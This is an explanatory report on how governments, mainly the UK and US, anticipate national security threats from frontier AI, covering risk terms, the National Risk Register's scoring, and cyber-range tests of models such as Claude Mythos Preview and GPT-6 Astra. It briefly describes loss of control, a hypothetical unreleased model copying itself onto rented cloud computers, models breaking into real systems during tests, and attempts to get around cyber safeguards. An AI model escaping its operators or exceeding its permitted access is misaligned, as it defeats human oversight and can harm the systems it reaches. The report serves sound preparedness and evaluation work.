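# Early warning of national security threats from frontier AI: how governments decide what to prepare for

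## What early warning means and which bodies do it

In national security, early warning is a judgement that a threat is coming, delivered while there is still time to reduce the harm. Governments have built warning systems for missile launches, invasions and epidemics, and some are now trying to build one for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). They want to avoid strategic surprise, which *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a paper from the American think tank SCSP, defines as an unforeseen event or development, often caused by an adversary.

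Officials may have to consider dangers from AI before those dangers exist. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that the US government should prepare for threats that leading researchers find plausible, without waiting for them to agree. That is a sensible standard for deciding what to look into, but a government cannot afford to prepare for every plausible threat. To choose among them, it needs a few terms with fixed meanings.

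### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 such models write and debug software, analyse scientific papers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the category by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power or model size, and includes the agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal) that developers build on the models. As newer models overtake it, last year's leading model stops counting as frontier AI but remains just as useful to an attacker. A model can also do more when someone gives it better tools or wider permissions, so a reassuring test result can go out of date even if the model itself hasn't changed.

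For the next few terms, take a criminal gang that locks hospitals' computers and demands a ransom. The gang is the *threat*: an actor with the capability, and the intent, to cause serious harm. The hospital's unpatched software is the *vulnerability*, the weakness that lets the threat through. Cancelled operations are the *consequence*. *Risk* combines the three, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), writes it in a form common among American security agencies:

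Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Because the formula multiplies its factors, reducing any one of them reduces the risk. The polio virus still exists, but vaccination has left few people vulnerable to it, so the risk is low. The hospital can cut its risk without acting against the gang, by patching its software or by keeping backups that shorten the disruption. The Federation warns against reading the formula as a literal equation, because attackers adapt. If one hospital patches its software, the gang may attack another. AI can raise all three factors together, by making attackers more capable, adding weak points to the systems that use it and leaving defenders less time to respond.

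*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, as when the gang asks a model to find a way into the hospital's network. *Loss of control* is when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. The definition of a threat therefore has to cover AI systems that tend to act harmfully as well as people who intend harm.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already had. For example, a model gives uplift if a novice can complete a laboratory procedure with its help but not with a textbook and a search engine. Expert-sounding answers give no uplift if the novice would have succeeded without them. The Federation points out that high scores on virology questions do not show that a model can help someone carry out harmful biological work.

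*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the moment hostile actors can use the capability. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments hold that China either already has models that match the new American ones in cyber capability or will have them in slightly less than a year. That would give American defenders less than a year of lead time, and possibly none. A hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its old equipment would have been warned too late to do so, though perhaps in time for quicker measures.

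A *false alarm* is a warning with no threat behind it, and a *miss* is a threat that arrives without a warning. An agency would raise a false alarm if it told hospitals to expect a wave of attacks because a model did very well in hacking exercises, when the model failed too often on real networks for criminals to use it. It would be a miss if testers tried a model on its own, saw weak results and gave no warning, and criminals then connected the model to better tools and broke in. An agency can reduce its misses by warning on thinner evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. This trade-off underlies the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks the wrong measures and waiting for proof risks being too late. Even afterwards, it may be unclear whether a warning was a false alarm. If the hospitals patch their systems and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong, or it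 may have prevented the attack.

### Warning about actors and warning about capabilities

Intelligence services usually warn about actors, such as people planning an attack. Before 11 September 2001, American agencies had a memo about people of interest at Arizona flight schools and intelligence that two known Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country, as a former head of the US cyber defence agency recalled in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). Such evidence concerns particular people, their movements and their intentions, so the authorities can respond by watching those people, arresting them or keeping them off a plane.

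A warning about a capability means that a model now makes some kind of attack easier, whoever might try it. The evidence comes mostly from tests. Because the warning doesn't identify specific attackers, the response has to be broad, such as patching software across a whole industry or limiting who may use the model.

Early warning for frontier AI mostly needs to track capabilities rather than actors. Watching actors works best when few people can do the harm, because agencies can then concentrate on those few. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that AI removes this limit by reducing the talent, materials and time needed to pose a serious threat. Their example is code-breaking. Half a dozen experts, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers in a year,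 at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most candidates will be worthless, but when answers are easy to check, even a tiny chance of success per attempt makes the search worthwhile. The argument is weaker for biology, where checking an idea often takes weeks in a laboratory.

Testing can also give warning months earlier, because testers can measure what a model does before anyone has formed a plan to use it. A water utility with old control systems may need all of that time. Generous and colleagues give a practical reason as well: analysts can often provide a useful warning about a class of threats without working out in detail how to create such a threat.

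Capability warnings have the drawback of being vague. They come with no date or target and no assurance that anyone will try to use the capability, which makes false alarms more likely. Agencies still need intelligence on actors to learn whether criminals or hostile states are adopting the capability. The two kinds of warning are awkward to combine in practice. Defense One (2026) observed that AI has a larger role in this year's US intelligence threat assessment than in earlier ones, but does not fit the categories used for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. If an AI system escaped its operators' control, the distinction would largely collapse, because the system would be both the actor and the capability.

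### Why frontier AI is an unusual warning problem

For most of the past 80 years, Generous and colleagues note, the United States was often the first to make disruptive breakthroughs, so its officials could use their own country's work to judge what rivals might achieve. With frontier AI, company staff usually see a new capability before governments do. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and that these internal uses involve the most capable versions and are among the least regulated.

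Governments therefore depend heavily on what companies tell them. Google DeepMind has committed to sharing information with the authorities when a model reaches a predefined critical level, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats such notices as a form of early warning because they give regulators time to prepare. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Thirty days is short compared with the time it takes to replace vulnerable equipment.

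The second difficulty is that the same skill serves defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and intruders exploit them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that the abilities that justify restricting a model, such as discovering vulnerabilities and generating working exploits, are also the ones that allied defenders need. Unlike an enemy missile, such a model may be good or bad news for a government, depending on who gets it first and how quickly they can use it. Analysts therefore have to judge who is likely to benefit as well as what the model can do. They also have to be careful with what they put in a warning, since a detailed notice to thousands of hospitals will reach criminal gangs too.

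Finally, a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. While the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can add filters, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Theft has much the same effect, and Wasil and colleagues warn that it could seriously weaken a government's ability to respond. Generous and colleagues observe that one government cannot control what developers in another country release.

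Officials therefore have until a model's release to ask its developer for a delay or stronger safeguards. After that, they can still patch software, watch for outbreaks and pursue criminals, but they can no longer prevent attackers from getting the model.

### The bodies that recur

Mehta divides the work of warning among three roles. Finders notice a dangerous capability, a coordinator sorts the reports and passes them on, and defenders act to reduce the harm. Agencies do not match these roles exactly, and several have more than one.

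In the United States:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence, protects the government's most sensitive networks and, under Executive Order 14409, determines which models pass a classified threshold for cyber capability.
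- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the defence of civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure protect theirs.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) brings together the work of the US intelligence agencies and issues their joint annual threat assessment.

In the United Kingdom:

- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after deployment and shares its findings with companies and national security partners, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).
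- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on cyber defence and works with UK AISI on threats that involve AI.
- The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, coordinates national risk assessment and emergency planning across ministries.

CAISSI is the least settled of the seven. By May 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which left outsiders with no new results against which to check its warnings. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about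 an eighth of its British counterpart's, and describes a new informal arrangement under which its officials report to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the arrangement to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre's new name reflects a change in American official language. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition for now and does not require agencies to alter older documents. "AI" in earlier federal documents, such as Executive Order 14409, therefore means the same technology as "SI" in later ones. Researchers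 commonly use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI far more capable than humans at intellectual work, so the word's appearance in a recent federal document does not indicate that officials believe such a system exists.

### From warning to preparation

The decisions come in a rough order. Officials first list and rank the threats that frontier AI might pose. Testers then find out what current models can do. They can try models' cyber attack skills on simulated networks, but they have to judge the danger of biological and chemical misuse without a full rehearsal, which would be unsafe. Information from developers, incidents and intelligence fills some of the gaps left by the tests. Analysts estimate how much time remains, and officials decide whether the incomplete evidence is strong enough to act on. They can settle part of that question in advance by setting a level of model ability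 that triggers a review. Then they choose preparations, preferably ones that will be useful even if the forecast is wrong. In 2026 the American and British governments had to make many of these decisions close together, after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills.

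## Listing the candidate threats and ranking them

Officials start by listing the dangers that experts, intelligence agencies and regulators take seriously. They describe each in enough detail to assess it, then rank them by likelihood and harm. The United Kingdom has done this for years with floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. It publishes much of its method, so it is a good country for studying how officials add AI threats to the list or remove them.

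### Where the long list comes from

Surveys of experts tend to produce long lists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of the study's 24 domains of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

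These alarming figures don't narrow the list much, because three quarters of the domains meet the threshold. The definition also covers two very different outcomes. A wave of cyber attacks could cost $100 billion and kill few people, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in one domain may be much less grave than a 10% chance in another. The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors, which helps an official decide whom to consult but not which attack to prepare for.

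The AI Risk Barometer surveyed a smaller group of 111 national security professionals, who work closer to these decisions. The sample is too small to distinguish between threats with similar scores. Even if it were random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Intelligence agencies start instead with the people who might do harm. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment of March 2026 is organized around hostile states and terrorist groups, so it is more useful for working out who might exploit a new model than what the model would let them do.

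Regulators have produced the shortest list. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most capable models agree to assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code is for companies, which can change their own models, but a government also has to consider the hospitals and water companies that an attacker might target.

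Officials can still end up with a lopsided list after consulting all of these. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism, which skewed its preparations towards terrorism. They propose choosing a few yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a human approves the AI's actions, and then finding a scenario for every combination, so three features give eight combinations. They applied this method to four classes of threat: cyber attack, biological misuse, loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power. They concede that a different team would choose different features, but critics could at least see the choice and dispute it.

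### Turning a hazard into a scenario

A threat described as "AI could help hackers attack the water supply" is too vague to score. An assessor needs to know who the attacker is, which step the model makes easier, what the target is, what harm would follow and which defences are already in place.

The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious dangers facing the country, includes a cyberattack on a water company. In the scenario, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, an attacker gets into the systems that run the company's equipment and releases destructive software. The company can no longer see or control what its systems are doing. Recovery could take several months, and people could die.

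To assess what AI adds to a threat, an official could specify the attacker, the step a model helps with, the target, the harm and the defences. Suppose a criminal gang with ordinary hacking skills targets a water company that supplies a million homes. The gang can already break into office computers but doesn't know how to get from there to the machines that control the pumps, and a model helps it with that step. The harm is several weeks without safe drinking water. The defences are a barrier between the office network and the pumps, staff who can work the pumps by hand, and a stock of bottled water.

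The official can now ask testers to find out whether a current model can do the step, and ask the water regulator to find out how many companies have the barrier. The answers may also show that the threat is smaller than it seemed. If the model only helps the gang write emails that the gang could already write without it, there is little uplift.

A biological scenario also needs to be specific. "AI could cause a pandemic" might be rewritten as "a small group with some laboratory training uses a model to get past a technical obstacle, then releases a disease that spreads before health services notice." Describing the obstacle matters because the group may get past it and still fail at the next one.

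### What survives the screening

Cyber attack and biological misuse usually stay on the list because governments already watch the attackers, testers can measure at least part of what a model contributes, and both threats can do harm on a national scale. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) lists cyber attacks, CBRN attacks and a future pandemic among the UK's most significant risks, whether or not AI is involved. An official who adds AI to one of these is amending an existing entry that a department is already in charge of.

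That familiarity gives them a screening advantage that has little to do with how dangerous they are. In a small trial of their method, Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing institutions could partly handle a cyber or biological crisis but were much less ready for loss of control or for a group using AI to concentrate power. The result is tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice. Still, one would expect it, since a threat that resembles an old one is easier to describe and assign to a department, and so more likely to stay on the list.

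Loss of control is the contested candidate. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include it. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a long-term challenge, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not promise to add loss of control, and the government did not include it among the risks it added in July.

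There are reasonable arguments for leaving out loss of control. No past disaster of this kind offers a base rate, and Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. The term also covers events ranging from a model ignoring an instruction to one taking over infrastructure, so two assessors could score it with different events in mind. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British departments assess attacks by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and assess accidents from data and modelling. An AI system acting against its operators does not clearly fit either category, and the choice determines whether the government looks two years ahead, as it does for attacks, or five, as it does for accidents.

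Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The case for listing such a threat is that it would be severe and that planners can learn a lot without knowing how likely it is. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let it order a shutdown. If nobody knows, the government has a gap in its preparations whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

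The objections are reasons not to give loss of control a precise score, but they are much weaker reasons to leave it off the list. A government could include one specific scenario and show a wide range of uncertainty around it. The British register already marks uncertainty on its charts.

### How the United Kingdom ranks its risks

The British government makes its full assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), in secret. It released the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

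Officials first identify risks by consulting experts inside and outside government, then assign each risk to a lead department, which assesses it and plans for it. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report on national preparedness, describes this as a clear line of accountability. It works best for a risk that belongs to one department, but an AI-enabled attack on a hospital could concern the departments for health, technology and home affairs.

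The lead department next writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 committee report, calls this a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely outcome. Officials can therefore interpret "reasonable" broadly. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the same committee, Hilton, a Cambridge researcher, reported that officials had chosen the influenza scenario partly by what it was reasonable for the health service to plan for. If so, the scenario reflected the government's capacity as well as the disease, and would mislead anyone who used it to compare influenza with other dangers.

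The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. For likelihood, it estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within the period. For impact, it scores seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services and security, and combines the scores into one figure. The likelihood bands below come from the UK Government's guide, and the bands for deaths and cost are the ones Hilton gave for the 2019 assessment.

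| Score | Likelihood (2026) | Impact label (2026) | Deaths (2019) | Economic cost (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | up to £10 million |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | £10–100 million |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | £100 million–£1 billion |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | £1–10 billion |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | over £10 billion |

The older impact bands still seem to be a fair guide. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a "moderate" risk in the 2026 register means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the 2019 row. The likelihood labels are easier to misread. The government's guide calls a 5–25% chance of a pandemic "high", while the magazine labels the same band "highly unlikely". Both make sense, because everything on the register is fairly unlikely and a 10% chance is high compared with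 the other risks.

Because the register's scale stops at 5, it can't distinguish between the largest disasters. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued in the same pattern. A disaster that killed a million people, the level that Saeri and colleagues used, would score 9 on the extended scale, but the register would give it the same 5 as one that killed 1,100. This is a serious limitation for AI threats because much of the argument for preparing early concerns the worst cases.

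Expert panels then review the scores. Under the current procedure, each panel has an independent chair and can challenge the department's evidence. In the 2019 round, chief scientific advisers, senior security officials and ministers also reviewed the assessment before approving it. The House of Lords committee criticised the secrecy of this process. After reading one version of the assessment, it concluded that much of it need not be secret. Some of the specialists whom the government asked to check the work on natural hazards lacked the security clearance to see all of that work. This problem would be worse for AI if the people who best understand a new model work for its developer and have no clearance.

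Finally, the government prepares the public register. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office combined some sensitive risks into groups and plotted each group at the average score of its risks. This protects secrets, but outsiders cannot tell whether a group contains one very rare, very deadly scenario among several milder ones.

### Two years, five years and the likelihood floor

Published accounts differ on how far ahead the UK looks for risks. The Cabinet Office's progress report of July 2026 gives the period as "two to five years". Mengesha and colleagues, writing the same summer, state that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 per year.

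According to the UK Government's guide, departments look two years ahead for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks and terrorism, and five years ahead for all other risks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

The two-year rule once applied more widely. Hilton reported that in 2019 the government replaced a five-year view with a two-year one and removed much of the long-term thinking. The House of Lords committee described the same two-year basis and asked for a return to five years. It also wanted a 15-year assessment for chronic, low-likelihood and especially serious risks, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). In January 2023 a minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed in the Lords that the main focus was on the next five years, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records.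 The register published later that year used the present division.

Mengesha and colleagues are therefore out of date about accidents and natural hazards, but still right about deliberate misuse of AI, which counts as malicious. Hilton's account of the 2019 assessment mentions the floor, but the published descriptions of the method from 2023 and 2026 do not, and their lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2%. The government may have dropped the floor or may still apply it to the classified version.

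The choice of time period can change a threat's likelihood score even when nobody's view of the danger has changed. Saeri and colleagues used a 10% chance over five years as a marker. If the risk is the same every year, that is about a 4% chance over two years, which lowers the score from 4 to 3. If the risk is growing, the two-year chance is even lower, because more of the risk falls in the later years.

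### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a department has three threats to assess under the 2019 rules, with a two-year horizon and a minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 per year. All the figures are invented.

The first threat is a ransomware attack on hospitals, which has a 10% chance of happening in the next two years and would kill 100 people. The second is a pandemic that a small group engineers with an AI model's help. Current models are not good enough for this, so the chance is only 1 in 200,000 in each of the first two years. Analysts expect better models in the third year and put the chance at 1 in 200 per year from then on. This pandemic would kill 500,000 people in the UK. The third threat is a worse pandemic, which has a constant chance of 1 in 150,000 per year and would kill 30 million people.

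Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives the *expected deaths*, a rough way to compare rare disasters with common ones.

| Invented threat | Chance in two years | Chance in five years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths over five years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ransomware | 10% | 23% | 100 | 23 | Listed: likelihood 4, impact 3 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.001% | 1.5% | 500,000 | about 7,500 | Dropped |
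| Extreme pandemic | 0.0013% | 0.0033% | 30 million | about 1,000 | Dropped |

Only the ransomware attack makes the list, although it has by far the lowest expected deaths. The engineered pandemic is left out because the assessment period ends just before the danger grows. With a five-year horizon, it would be included, with a likelihood score of 3 and the top score for impact. The extreme pandemic would be left out even with a longer horizon, because its yearly probability never reaches the minimum.

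The floor also requires more precision than the estimates have. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 150,000 from one of 1 in 50,000 for an attack that has never happened, yet the floor excludes the threat at the first figure and keeps it at the second. Hilton objected that the 2019 method forced assessors to exclude risks based on very speculative numbers.

A longer horizon also has drawbacks. The case for listing the engineered pandemic depends on the forecast for the third year, and if better models do not arrive, the government will have ranked a danger that never existed. Preparations for other risks may also help against a threat that is left off the list. The government plans for consequences that many risks share, and hospitals that are ready for a natural pandemic would be better prepared for an engineered one. Such preparations help least against threats that are unlike anything on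 the register.

### The influenza plan

Before Covid-19, the UK had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic. Its risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. For new infectious diseases other than influenza, the register gave a figure of up to 100 deaths. The peer who opened a House of Lords debate in January 2023 compared that figure with some 211,000 deaths from Covid-19 (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

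Civil servants told Hilton that the low 2017 figures had been justifiable on the evidence at the time, but academic papers available that year already warned that other diseases could kill millions. Hilton also thought that assessors gave too much weight to recent events. They added volcanic ash to the list only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s showed that ash was a likely hazard.

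Once officials had settled on influenza, they based the rest of the planning on it. The Department of Health's strategy mentioned possible school closures and isolating the sick, but not lockdowns. Hilton found that the focus on influenza also affected stockpiles and vaccine development. The plans did not allow for people spreading the disease before they had symptoms or without ever having any, and this kind of spread was one reason Covid-19 was so hard to contain.

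The government now accepts part of the criticism. In its July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office acknowledges that it had based the worst-case scenario on influenza and says it has since widened its approach to all five routes by which diseases spread. The register now includes "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, with a 5–25% chance and the highest impact score. The government has also held its largest ever pandemic exercise.

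That improves planning for disease, because planners no longer have to guess the pathogen. It helps less with AI, which has no settled equivalent of the five routes. A plan for a gang that attacks one hospital group at a time could fail if a model let the same gang attack fifty at once, even though both would count as cyber attacks in the register. The House of Lords committee had proposed using several scenarios wherever a risk could take several forms. Mengesha and colleagues would go further and plan around what the government must be able to do, without ranking scenarios by likelihood.

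### Where AI sits now

The British government treats AI mainly as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. An *acute risk* is a distinct event that calls for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, points out that chronic risks can also make acute ones more likely or more serious. On this view, AI could worsen acute threats much as a warming climate worsens floods.

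Classifying AI as a chronic risk works reasonably well for misuse. Whenever departments update the NSRA or the register, they have to show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the emergencies they are responsible for. The department that assesses cyber attacks should therefore consider how AI helps attackers. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the classification leaves only one active way to plan for sudden AI emergencies, a separate check on the government's ability to respond. That criticism seems too strong for cyber and biological attacks, but it is fairer for loss of control, where the AI system itself would be the emergency and no existing entry covers it. The Cabinet Office wrote in 2023 that AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks.

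The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register. The government promised in a 2023 white paper to create a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. A specialist register can cover threats that don't fit well into national emergency planning. But the government bases its plans for the most severe emergencies on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), so a threat that appears only on the specialist register may get less preparation.

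The seven risks that the government added in July 2026 show the approach in practice. The UK Government's guide names them as:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", meaning a widespread technology outage
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
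- accidental damage to the national gas network

Defence Online (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine also count a cyber attack on police systems among the additions, which the guide does not name separately.

None of the seven entries is an AI scenario. The water entry reflects reported attacks on the sector, and the outage entry draws on the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a fault in widely used security software disrupted computers around the world. The guide treats AI as something that makes existing threats worse, explaining that it can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the changes, also told the public that AI gives criminals new ways to attack.

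The scores do not show how much of the danger comes from AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacks on data, water and police systems each have a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact. An outsider cannot tell whether the water attack would have scored lower without AI, or whether the department expects better AI models within its two-year period. The additions are evidence that the government is worried about cyber attacks and regards AI as part of the reason, but not that it has assessed a catastrophe caused by AI and found it unlikely.

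Other countries show that AI need not be classed as a chronic risk. In an Australian exercise, 64 experts applied the British method directly to AI threats, which shows that scoring them is feasible, although the scores still depend on expert judgement where there are few past incidents to learn from. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents among the emergencies authorities should prepare for. This listing gives AI a place in emergency planning before anyone has agreed how likely an incident is, but it does not establish which incident officials should prepare for first.

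## Testing models for the ability to attack computer networks

A department that has listed a cyber attack on a water company still needs to know whether a current model could carry out any part of it. Testers can check this fairly directly on a simulated network, but the score depends heavily on how they set up the test, and an official who doesn't know the set-up can easily misread the score.

### How testers build an evaluation

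Testers first choose a skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The simplest way to measure it is with an isolated task called a *capture-the-flag* challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can mark the answer, so testers can set many challenges at several levels of difficulty and compare one model with another. A high score shows that the model has the individual skills, but not that it can combine them over the many hours that a real attack takes.

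To test whether a model can complete a whole attack, governments build simulated networks called cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute first adapted public challenges, then built its own ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Ranges give a better idea than challenges of what a model could do to a company, but they provide far fewer examples. UK AISI had only two ranges in the months after Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

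The testers then give the model tools and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The tools include a *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. A larger budget lets the model try more ideas. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits each isolated task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and that this limit understates what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and it also solved the sixth every time without the limit.

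Testers also have to decide how much freedom to give a model. OpenAI reports that UK AISI gave models internet access in some range tests so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Internet access makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous, and in several tests in 2026 models broke into real systems. UK AISI also turns off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with an attack. Its scores therefore measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around the safeguards, and they overstate what an ordinary customer could get from it. The difference can be large. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, so about one in twelve succeeded.

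A model may take a different approach on each attempt, so testers run it repeatedly. If it succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts would narrow that range, but testers often have little time. The testing company Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, including some on an older model for comparison, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

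Finally, testers compare the model with skilled people. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its isolated tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to work out how long a task can take an expert before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. A 50% threshold would have given a longer time for the same model. Human completion time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

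### UK AISI's results from April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level isolated tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

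Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial part, so the test hardly measured its skill with industrial equipment, and the result shouldn't have reassured the operators of power stations and water works.

UK AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but finishing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement. A warning based on the April test would have been out of date even though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

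By then the isolated tasks were becoming too easy. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, so the institute could no longer tell how much harder a task the model could manage. Private testers had the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that AI agents from the security company Armadin, with extra training and human expertise, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin's co-founder David Slater thought such tests covered only the fundamentals and were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

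UK AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the range's defences. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, the institute did not deliberately plant a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

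UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run of this cybersecurity simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. One GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, which readers can use to calculate how much chance might have affected the result.

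| Range | Model | Runs solved | True success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
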